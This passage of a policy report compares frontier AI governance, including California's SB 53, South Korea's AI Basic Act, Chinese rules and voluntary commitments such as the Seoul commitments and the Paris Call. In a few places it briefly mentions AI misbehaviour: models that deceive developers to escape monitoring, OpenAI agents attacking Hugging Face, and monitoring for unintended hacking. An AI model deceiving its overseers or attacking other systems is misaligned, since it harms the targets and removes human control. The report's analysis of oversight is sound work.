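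Countries that host AI developers can also refuse to take part. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported that more than 60 signatories supported the 2025 Paris AI summit statement, but that the United States and Britain did not. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security. So a text vague enough to attract 60 signatures can still be rejected by a country that wants something firmer.

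States that refuse to take part create a problem for the fourth view. If a rule has authority only when everyone has agreed to it, the United States or China can stop any rule by staying away. If agreement by most states is enough, the majority is imposing a rule on states that rejected it, which the view was meant to prevent. A sensible solution is to open the process to everyone, with a real chance to change the text, but give no state a veto. States that stay out aren't bound, except by basic duties like the one Albania neglected. This position is more modest than the slogan suggests, and it leaves the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, free to stay out.

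Governments also don't always speak for their people. The rulers of Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and China don't have to win elections. Even in democracies, a prime minister can normally sign a statement like the Call without asking parliament. France's president didn't sign it, but the president of the European Commission did, so whether the French were represented depends on which office one thinks speaks for them.

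This weakens the authority of international agreements but doesn't make the alternatives look better. A Kenyan has at least some influence over Kenya's government and none over California's. Domestic law rests on imperfect consent too, since most Californians have probably never heard of SB 53. States can also make agreements more representative by requiring parliaments to ratify them, or by giving other groups a vote, as the labour conventions do for unions and employers. The knowledge argument doesn't depend on governments. Okolo and Raji note that policy experts and civil-society groups from countries including Kenya, Bangladesh, India and Fiji attended the 2018 conference that produced a set of universal guidelines for AI.

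### Regional rules and open accession

Countries can also start by working with their neighbours. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a declaration on AI and a proposed $60 billion fund for computing infrastructure and new companies. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed on the Santiago Declaration in 2023 and have proposed an intergovernmental council. The Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN published a guide in 2024 that sets three levels of human oversight according to risk and includes templates organisations can adapt for their own assessments.

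Okolo and Raji see these efforts as a way for smaller countries to pool expertise and avoid duplicating work. None of the texts binds a frontier developer, so their immediate effect on frontier AI is probably small. They may matter more as preparation for negotiations. The African Union has a seat in the G20, and a delegate with a position shared by dozens of governments is harder to ignore than one who comes to comment on an American draft. That still takes money and staff, so Okolo and Raji also ask for travel funding, rotating leadership and working groups with real decision-making power.

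Another partial answer is open accession, which lets states join a treaty later even if they had no part in negotiating it. The Council of Europe's AI convention allows this, and eight non-European countries signed the organisation's older convention on data protection. Accession respects consent, because each state decides for itself whether to join. But a state that joins late usually has to accept the text as it is, which is what Okolo and Raji object to.

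Rules for everyone don't have to be negotiated by everyone at the start. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer only after its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries comply. The protocol also lets its parties tighten the agreed limits by vote, without negotiating a new treaty. An AI agreement could use a similar procedure for compute thresholds and reporting deadlines, the details most likely to need changing. A country such as Kenya could then join and vote on changes even if it had no part in the first draft.

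## How to tell a general feature from a national one, and where the distinction fails

Nobody would expect Kenya to copy the parts of SB 53 that send reports to a Californian emergency office or tie some duties to revenue in US dollars. The law also requires developers to look for dangers in their models and tell the government when something goes badly wrong, and those duties might be useful almost anywhere. Much of the dispute between sceptics and people who think the rules generalise is about which features are national and which are general.

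### Support factors and functions

A policy that worked in one place may fail in another because it needs other things in order to work. Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie call these "support factors" in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). In one of their examples, young pupils in a large Tennessee experiment in the 1980s learned more in smaller classes. California then cut class sizes for young pupils statewide in 1996, with disappointing results. It suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms, so schools hired many people without full qualifications and took over rooms they had been using for other things. The schools in Tennessee's experiment already had the teachers and the space. In this report, an enabling condition is a support factor that some countries have and others lack.

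In *An Introduction to Comparative Law*, Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz similarly advise comparing rules by function. A lawyer who asks what formalities a foreign country requires for a contract may find none and conclude that its law has a gap. Zweigert and Kötz would instead ask how that country protects people from being held to a promise they didn't seriously mean. The answer might be a notary, a waiting period or a sympathetic judge, which are functional equivalents.

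Cartwright's idea helps identify what a rule depends on, and functional comparison helps identify what else could serve the same purpose. Neither shows whether a feature comes from the technology, from government in general or from one country's history. The sorting below is meant to show this, but it is this report's own synthesis, and nobody has tested it on other laws.

### The method

1. State the rule's function without using its legal form. In the invented country of Arden, the function of the accident-reporting rule is that people who can order repairs learn about accidents in time.
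2. List the enabling conditions. Arden needs engineers who understand the reports, and developers who expect trouble if they hide an accident.
3. Sort each feature by its source.

There are five possible sources:

- **The hazard.** Anyone who steals a file of weights can copy it, so developers everywhere need to guard it.
- **The needs of any state.** Every government, elected or not, wants to know about serious dangers on its territory and to have someone it can hold responsible.
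- **The needs of any market economy.** Private companies want to keep trade secrets and to know in advance which rules cover them.
- **The needs of any democracy under law.** Officials have to act under published rules, courts have to be able to review penalties, and the public needs some way to find out whether officials are doing their job.
- **One country's own arrangements.** These include its constitution, its existing agencies, and numbers that its legislators settled on by bargaining.

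A feature goes into the most general group that can explain it. Three tests help to decide which group that is.

The removal test is to imagine the rule without the feature. If the rule would still do its job, other countries don't need the feature.

The substitution test is whether another institution could do the same job. If one could, other countries may need the job done but don't need this particular institution.

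The contrast test requires a country that faces the same hazard but lacks the feature. If that country manages the hazard just as well, the feature is probably unnecessary. Comparing countries can also rule out explanations. For example, if an authoritarian state and two democracies all impose the same duty, democracy alone can't explain it. For frontier AI, the test can mostly only rule out explanations, because there are statutes to compare but hardly any results.

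### South Korea as a democratic contrast

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* reports that the Act took effect on 22 January 2026, together with its enforcement decree, the government's detailed rules for applying it. The Act's stated purposes include protecting human rights and "strengthening national competitiveness", as translated in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). One chapter covers developing the AI industry.

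Article 32 of Korea's AI Act is the closest match to SB 53. It requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must then submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, according to ECIPE's *Korea's New AI Law*. The paper also argues that the Act isn't derived from the EU's. Other articles require foreign companies to appoint a domestic agent and let the government investigate and impose fines (official list of articles, Korea Legislation Research Institute, 2025).

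Many details are still unsettled. Haggard and McKinney expect the ministry to keep writing notices and guidelines into 2027. The law firm Baker Botts describes a draft notice under which developers would submit results within three months of confirmation that a system is covered, within a month of a material change or new risk, within seven days of a serious incident, and once a year after that.

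### China as a non-democratic contrast

China has its own frontier developers, so its government faces the hazard where companies train the models. South Korea's government has not so far had to deal with the hazard at that stage. China has binding rules for AI services and separate, mostly voluntary guidance on catastrophic risks.

Under measures in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The technical standard for these assessments, first published in 2024, lists 31 risks. Most of them concern the content a model produces, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Separate rules from November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cybersecurity incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to do so within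 four. These rules aren't specific to AI, but they could cover an attack by an AI agent.

China's guidance looks much more like California's law. The second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which the national cybersecurity standards committee helped publish in September 2025, discusses loss of human control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It advises developers to set red lines for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, test their models against those lines, and reduce the risks before release.

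Haggard and McKinney think other governments won't copy Beijing's rules, because China designed them for its own market and political system. That seems right about the content rules. It is less convincing for the guidance, since most items on the Shanghai list resemble provisions in SB 53.

### Taking SB 53 apart

The table gives the result of applying the method to the statute, whose final text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The reasons follow.

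| Feature | Its job | Sources that could explain the job | What is Californian or American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Make developers look for dangers, and let outsiders check | The hazard (looking); any state (official checks); democracy (public checks) | The developer writes its own standard |
| Incident reports | Tell people who can respond | The hazard; any state | The emergency office, the 15 days and the narrow definition |
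| Whistleblower protection | Reveal what managers hide | Any state; democracy, when the news embarrasses the government | Private lawsuits, and cover for risk staff only |
| 10²⁶ operations | Pick out the models worth checking | Any state with limited staff; any market economy | The number |
| $500 million in revenue | Spare smaller companies | Any market economy | The number |
| Attorney-general penalties | Make breaches costly | Any state; democracy (court review) | An elected enforcer and a $1 million cap |
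| Deference to federal law | Help the law survive pressure from Washington | None of the general sources | All of it |

California's law requires developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including how they set danger thresholds, secure model weights and manage models they use only in-house. A California State Assembly committee described transparency as the law's means of ensuring safety and accountability. These two aims are separable. If California removed the duty to publish and kept the rest, developers would still have to look for dangers, but journalists and customers could no longer check their plans.

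South Korea passes the substitution test here, at least on paper, because the results go to its minister instead of the public. Chinese guidance also includes looking for dangers, so democracy can't be the only reason for doing it. Publication isn't unique to democracies either, since the Shanghai laboratory published its framework. Democracy adds the freedom to use a published document against the company and the officials who should be supervising it.

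The Californian wording is also weaker than that of an earlier version, which required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final text requires them to describe how they "approach" each topic.

California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The duty to report is a general feature, because without it a government may learn about an incident from the newspapers. Another country could easily choose a different office to receive the reports, as California's legislators did during drafting when they replaced the attorney general with the Office of Emergency Services.

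Incident-reporting deadlines vary too much for any one of them to follow from the hazard. South Korea's draft allows seven days. The EU code allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms, according to CSIS. The hazard explains why some reports must be fast, because an agent attacking hospitals could do more harm before a 15-day deadline passes. Slower reports are still useful for learning how to prevent the next incident.

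California's SB 53 requires developers to report incidents, but its definition of an incident leaves out many near misses. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and stolen weights or loss of control that lead to death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody was reported hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack under SB 53 only if the agents had deceived the company in that way. A country that wants to hear about near misses should adopt the reporting duty but write a broader definition.

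**Whistleblower protection.** The duty to report incidents depends partly on employees, who can disclose incidents that a developer hides. An employee who sues under SB 53 must show that speaking up contributed to their being punished. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Courts can order the company to pay a winning employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

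None of the article headings in South Korea's Act mentions whistleblowers, but since 2011 the country has had a general law that protects people who report breaches of listed statutes. Government investigators could also uncover some of what whistleblowers would report. Any government can benefit from informants inside companies, and in 2019 China's central government told officials to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations and hidden dangers. But a democracy also needs to protect employees whose warnings embarrass the government, and Chinese insiders have much less reason to expect that protection.

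A threshold that limits which models a law covers is useful everywhere, because no regulator can examine every model and companies need to know before training whether the law will apply. But California's figure of 10²⁶ operations isn't a natural boundary. South Korea uses it too, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), although Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* reports that the draft decree also required a system to meet criteria set by the minister. The match is weak evidence for the number, because the two governments may not have chosen it independently (Galton's problem).

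The same threshold also has a different effect in South Korea. In California it brings the leading local companies under the law. On the estimates that Schwab and colleagues used, no South Korean developer had trained a model above it by the end of July 2026, so in South Korea it has so far covered only foreign companies.

California's revenue threshold fails the removal test as a safety measure, because the law would cover a larger number of dangerous models without it. Its purpose is economic. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but conceded that they might pose catastrophic risks later. If South Korea copied the threshold, it could excuse the country's most important developer from the main duties. South Korea plans to spend 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) on a frontier model from March 2027, and the winning bidder could be a new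 company set up for the project, according to The Standard's *South Korea plans to develop US$3.5 billion frontier AI model*. Such a company might have no revenue from the previous year, so it would fall below the threshold unless its affiliates earned enough.

Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalties, which include penalties for breaking a promise in the developer's own framework. Without penalties, the framework would be close to a voluntary commitment. But a ministry could impose them just as well, subject to court review, as South Korea's does, although the maximum fine there is only about one forty-fifth of California's. Another country can therefore use a different enforcer, but that enforcer may be much weaker.

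### What comes from American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, which the court saw as forcing them to take positions on controversial subjects. American courts are more lenient when a law only makes a business disclose plain facts about what it sells.

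SB 53 seems to be written with such cases in mind. A developer describes its own practices in its own words, and the ban on misleading statements exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. The link to those cases is an inference, because the legislature's findings don't mention free speech. The First Amendment also can't explain why California chose disclosure, because a duty to secure model weights would compel no speech and so would be easier to defend against a free speech challenge. The veto of SB 1047 better explains the light approach.

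Federal pre-emption, the power of federal law to override state law, has more clearly shaped SB 53. The law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. State officials may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of California's. When the state reviews the law's definitions each year, it must also align them with federal ones as far as the law's purposes allow.

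The threat of federal preemption can change state laws even before Congress acts. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado then replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original. In Utah, a House committee approved a bill with California's two thresholds without dissent, but the bill died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

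Congress may now take a different approach. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, would bar states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan has since proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

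South Korea has no states with their own AI statutes, so it could delete all of SB 53's clauses on federal law and lose nothing. Brazil and India are federations and might need similar clauses. The five-way sorting therefore has a small flaw, because a feature can be useful to all federations without being useful to every country or peculiar to one.

### Any rule looks general if the description is loose enough

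California, South Korea and China all agree that companies should assess their models for risk, but these assessments can test for very different things. A Chinese company may satisfy much of its compulsory assessment by showing that its chatbot avoids content the government forbids, which reveals little about whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent.

The functional method makes this mistake easy. Zweigert and Kötz told lawyers to presume that different legal systems reach similar practical results, and to recheck their work if they found a large difference. But someone who keeps rephrasing the function will always find a version under which the systems match.

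A stricter description should name the harm, the person who has to find out about it, and what that person can do next. A real institution should also be able to fail it. One example is "before release, someone with the power to delay a model learns whether it gives expert help with biological weapons." China's compulsory assessment probably fails this test, because its standard concentrates on content. SB 53 only partly passes, because the developer can delay its own model but the law gives no Californian official that power. The method can therefore be used to find faults in the home country's rule, not only to justify exporting it.

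Choosing the description still takes judgment, and a government that wants others to adopt its law will prefer a flattering one. Writing the description before looking at other countries would help, as would having someone from the adopting country write it. A Kenyan official, for example, might begin with how Kenya would learn about a dangerous model, which SB 53 doesn't address.

### Some features work only together

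The removal test can mislead because it takes away only one feature at a time. Illinois, for example, requires audits and protects whistleblowers. Suppose a hidden safety failure can come to light only if an outside auditor finds it or a protected employee reports it. Either route still works without the other, so each feature seems dispensable when tested alone. A country that dropped both for that reason would have no way to discover the failure.

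California's legislators dropped the annual audits that a draft of SB 53 would have required from 2030. Whistleblower protection therefore matters more in California's law than in Illinois's, which has the same wording but also requires audits. New York's AI law includes neither audits nor whistleblower protection, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

A national feature can also be mistaken for a general one. Reports to an office are useless if the office can't act on them, and its power to act is useless without the reports, so both look essential. Another country might then copy both when a single inspector with authority to stop a model would have worked better.

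Features should be tested in groups. Leaving aside the clauses about federal law, SB 53 has six main features, which make 63 possible combinations. Most of these don't need testing, because only features that serve the same purpose can substitute for one another or depend on one another. Audits, whistleblowers and government inspectors should be tested together because they all uncover hidden facts, while the compute threshold can be left out of that test because it serves a different purpose.

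This works only if someone knows which support factors are in the group, and these are hard to notice at home because they are always there. A Californian legislator drafting a disclosure law has little reason to list the state's newspapers, its class-action lawyers or the ease with which engineers change jobs. People from a country considering the rule are more likely to notice what it depends on, so they should help draw up the list.

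### Democracies want different things

If South Korea and the United States are both democracies but make different rules, it isn't clear what "the needs of any democracy" means. In September 2026, while executives at OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for slower development, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, wrote that his country couldn't risk slowing down. He argued that slowing down is quite different for a country that is ahead than for one that is catching up, according to The Korea Times' *Korea cannot afford to slow down AI development* (2026). That same week, President Trump called concerns about AI safety a hoax. The Utah bill shows that members of the same party in one country can also disagree.

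These are mainly disagreements about how much risk to accept for the sake of growth, and elections exist to settle such questions. Democracy under law limits how officials pursue whatever answer they reach. A democratic government may decide to develop AI as fast as it can, but it shouldn't fine a developer under a secret rule or deny it an appeal to a court. Bae himself wanted work on safety and trust to keep pace with development.

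The reply preserves the category by narrowing it. The narrower category doesn't include a published safety framework, a compute threshold or any particular deadline, so it can't support a claim that democracies as such need California's law.

South Korea's science ministry will run the tender for the new frontier model, and the government plans to take an equity stake in the project. Under Article 32, the developer would send its safety results to the science minister. An official who has committed public money, and perhaps a career, to the model has a reason to judge those results leniently. In a democracy, someone outside the ministry should also be able to see them, such as a parliamentary committee, the national auditor or the public. California's attorney general has no comparable stake in OpenAI, although the state depends on the industry for jobs and taxes.

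### There are very few cases

Political scientists who compare countries have long complained of having many variables and few cases, as Arend Lijphart put it in 1971. The problem is extreme for frontier AI rules. California, the EU and South Korea have binding duties in force for the largest models, and a few other American states have passed laws much like California's. China differs from California in its party system, state ownership, censorship and access to chips. If the two treat incidents differently, any of these differences could be the reason.

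South Korea is also an imperfect contrast. It is a democracy, and its people are exposed to the hazard because they use the models, but it has no frontier developer yet. Its reliance on reports to a minister may reflect how Korea is governed, or only the fact that most of the companies concerned are abroad.

Older hazards offer many more cases to compare. Almost every country, whether a democracy, a monarchy or a one-party state, is a party to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation. Its standards make prevention the sole purpose of accident investigation and exclude apportioning blame. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential scheme since 1976 that lets pilots report near misses to someone other than the agency that might punish them. China and South Korea later set up confidential schemes of their own. This record is far better evidence that incident reporting suits many kinds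 of government than any comparison of three young AI laws. The confidential schemes also suggest a feature that SB 53 lacks, a place to report near misses that is separate from the enforcer.

The analogy with aviation is limited because aircraft crash in public and leave wreckage, while a developer may be the only one who knows that a model misbehaved. Pilots also have a more direct personal interest in safe aircraft than an AI company's managers have in safe models. Aviation therefore supports the general idea of incident reporting, but it doesn't show what counts as an AI incident or whether companies will report one honestly.

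### A national limit can become everyone's limit

Some features that the sorting treats as national often matter to other countries when the developer is based in California. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, for example, excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". This looks like an ordinary national feature, since many countries would write an exception for their own armed forces, but the same framework covers models that people use all over the world. If a developer follows only the statutory definition, its published assessment can leave out dangers from what the federal government may lawfully do with the model, including dangers that matter a great deal to people in Seoul or Nairobi.

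The same applies to redactions, which a developer may make in its published documents to protect US national security. A foreign reader sees the same redacted page as an American but, unlike the American, has no elected government that can ask for the rest. If Congress replaces the state laws, it will also change the protection of people abroad, who have no part in this dispute about American federalism.

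The distinction survives this objection if a feature counts as general only when other countries need it in their own law. South Korea doesn't need an exception for the American government, so California's exception is still a national feature even though Koreans live with its consequences. Outsiders can still have a legitimate interest in a national feature. Only a few governments can impose limits of this kind on frontier developers, much as only a few can use supply-dependent controls, so outsiders have a stronger claim to be consulted about these limits than about most domestic law.

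It also matters which duties a developer's home government can carry out on other countries' behalf. California can do this for testing but not for incident reports. SB 53 allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign governments, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. South Korea's minister could read a Californian developer's published framework online but might never learn of its last serious incident. A Korean duty to report incidents would give the ministry information that California doesn't have to share.

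## Whether voluntary commitments work outside their home country

Voluntary commitments are easier to extend across borders than any other kind of rule because no parliament has to pass them. South Korea's science minister, for example, could ask developers to promise to tell him about incidents in California, and they could agree the same day. But a company may break its promise when keeping it becomes expensive, and nobody can take it to court simply for doing so.

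### Why a company might keep a promise it could break

A company has a reason to keep a promise if breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Hiring an auditor might cost a frontier developer a few million dollars, so the prospect of a week of bad press could be enough to make it keep a promise to hire one. Delaying a model's release for six months might cost billions, and bad press alone probably won't be enough to make a developer keep a promise to do that.

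Fear of legislation can deter companies from breaking voluntary commitments. When companies promise to test their models, they give legislators a reason to wait, and a conspicuous failure to keep that promise removes the reason. This pressure may be strongest in the United States and China, where most developers are based, and in the EU, where many want to sell. If Kenya's parliament threatened the same law, developers would have little to fear from it.

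Consumer law can punish some broken promises as deception. The US Federal Trade Commission has long used its power over deceptive business practices against companies that broke their own privacy promises. The EU has a similar rule for companies that claim to follow a code of conduct and then don't, but it covers only firm, verifiable commitments. In both places the deception must also be likely to affect what consumers do. A promise to guard model weights would be hard to enforce this way, because few people choose a chatbot based on how its maker stores the weights.

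A government can also make a promise enforceable by writing it into a contract. The American government has the most to offer companies in such contracts, but a powerful customer can press them to weaken their commitments as well as strengthen them. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to drop Anthropic unless it lifted its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

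Investors and staff add pressure on companies to keep their commitments mainly in the United States, because lawsuits are easier to bring there and Californian engineers can change jobs freely. Pressure from reputation is less tied to one country. A hospital in Nairobi can read that a company broke a commitment and buy from a competitor instead, if one sells a comparable model.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

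Seven American companies made eight promises to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies agreed to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also agreed to label AI-generated media, publish what their models can and can't do, study harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. They intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

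The July version of the White House commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders could have signed without promising anything about its own models. In September, the White House changed the commitments to cover any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish safety frameworks explaining what they would do if a model reached one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the first sixteen signatories included companies from the United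 States, China and the United Arab Emirates.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI joined the commitments, although China did not sign the governments' declaration at the same summit, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes. Zhipu therefore made a promise to the British and South Korean governments that its own government had not publicly backed. Tech Monitor reported that Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said other regulatory measures would have to accompany them.

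In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments published by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has close ties to the industry ministry. They agreed to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and support research on frontier safety. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argued a month later that Chinese and Western companies were making increasingly similar promises. But the Chinese text seems to have no equivalent of the Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high.

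Voluntary commitments may also be harder to ignore in China, because a company that ignored a promise its regulators cared about would have to face them again at its next compulsory security assessment. The commitments could therefore work well in China but do very little in a country that copied only the text.

### What Washington asked for in 2026

American officials have tested some frontier models before release under voluntary agreements that began in the Biden years. The testers work at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and look for risks involving cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

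On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that built on this. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says the order directed officials to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to certain frontier models for 30 days before deployment. Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over worries that it would make American companies less competitive. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, administers classified benchmarks under the scheme. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form", but a developer thinking of refusing would also have had to consider the government's other powers, such as the power to issue export orders, which it used against Anthropic that month.

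Another government could copy the 30-day window but not the classified tests. It would need its own testers, and developers would need a reason to give them access. Britain met both conditions in late 2024, when its AI safety institute and its American counterpart tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. The companies got expert help in finding flaws, which gave them a reason to cooperate even without a British law requiring it. A country without such experts would have much less to offer in return for the same access.

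Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers how companies supervise themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, they agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of the chip company AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

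Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. Each company could therefore choose an agreeable auditor and ask it an easy question. The signatories do plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and parts of the Accord could eventually become law. Outsiders can at least check whether the signatories keep their later agreement to hire auditors by the end of December.

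Companies elsewhere could easily adopt most of this. A German company already has a supervisory board separate from its managers, and a committee of that board could do the job of the American one. It would be harder to reproduce the reason for signing, which was presumably to stay on good terms with a president who can help or hurt the company in many ways.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies and four civil-society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest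 Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

The list stayed open, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to it but left out the Japanese company Sakana AI without explaining why. The text also changed slightly. The Canadian version calls for quick results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

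The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Both companies had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they were willing to make some voluntary commitments. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but not the Accord, and only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

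The developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks. They also promise to have ways of shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. This partly matches the shutdown duty in California's vetoed SB 1047. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories collectively agree to publish their evaluation results in a standard format, leaving out sensitive findings.

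The promise about outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that doesn't already admit outside evaluators can therefore say that admitting them wouldn't be appropriate. The signatories also "recognize the value" of sharing information about incidents and will explore whether a new mechanism would help. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it.

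The effect of one clause could vary widely by country. The signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards established or recognized by competent national authorities". In France, that could mean the EU's rules. If Sierra Leone has no authority that sets standards for frontier models, the clause gives companies nothing to comply with there unless the country recognises standards set elsewhere. Doing so would take little effort and might be its most useful way to use the clause.

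### What the scores measured

The most detailed study of whether companies kept their promises is already out of date, because its evidence stops at the end of 2024. In it, Wang and colleagues examined sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments and divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got the point only if its own publications showed it had done what the indicator described. Two authors scored every company independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team discussed the remaining cases.

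The sixteen companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. They did worst on securing their model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it reports. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with governments, and no company met the one for helping citizens understand the technology.

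Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated media, partly because companies that made no images or audio got the points automatically. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but they also do this to sell the models.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Apart from one promise about public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights. The study also can't show that the promises changed anything, because nobody scored the companies before they signed. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices already matched the promises more closely, in which case some of the apparent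 compliance would have happened anyway.

The study provides almost no evidence about differences between countries because only two of the sixteen companies were based outside the United States. Cohere, from Canada, scored 43%, and Stability AI, from Britain, scored 37%, slightly below the average for the companies that signed at the same time.

### The Seoul signatories by home country

The Seoul commitments allow a better comparison because twenty companies from six countries eventually signed them. The companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris AI summit in February 2025. That month, the Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, assessed the original sixteen signatories and found that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not kept every part of the promise.

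Eight of the twenty signatories still had no published framework by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Twelve companies had published one by early 2025, and *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an American group that tests frontier models, named all of them except Nvidia. The table sorts the signatories by home country.

| Home country | Signatories | Had published a framework |
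|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| South Korea | 2 | 1 (NAVER) |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 (G42) |
| Canada | 1 | 1 (Cohere) |
| France | 1 | 0 |

About four in five American signatories had published a framework, compared with one in three of the others. The promise may have worked best in the United States because most of the pressures on companies exist there, but size and technical ambition might explain the difference equally well. The American group contains most of the companies at the frontier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before they went to Seoul, so they were promising something they already did. IBM and Inflection, the two American signatories without a framework, were not among the leading developers.

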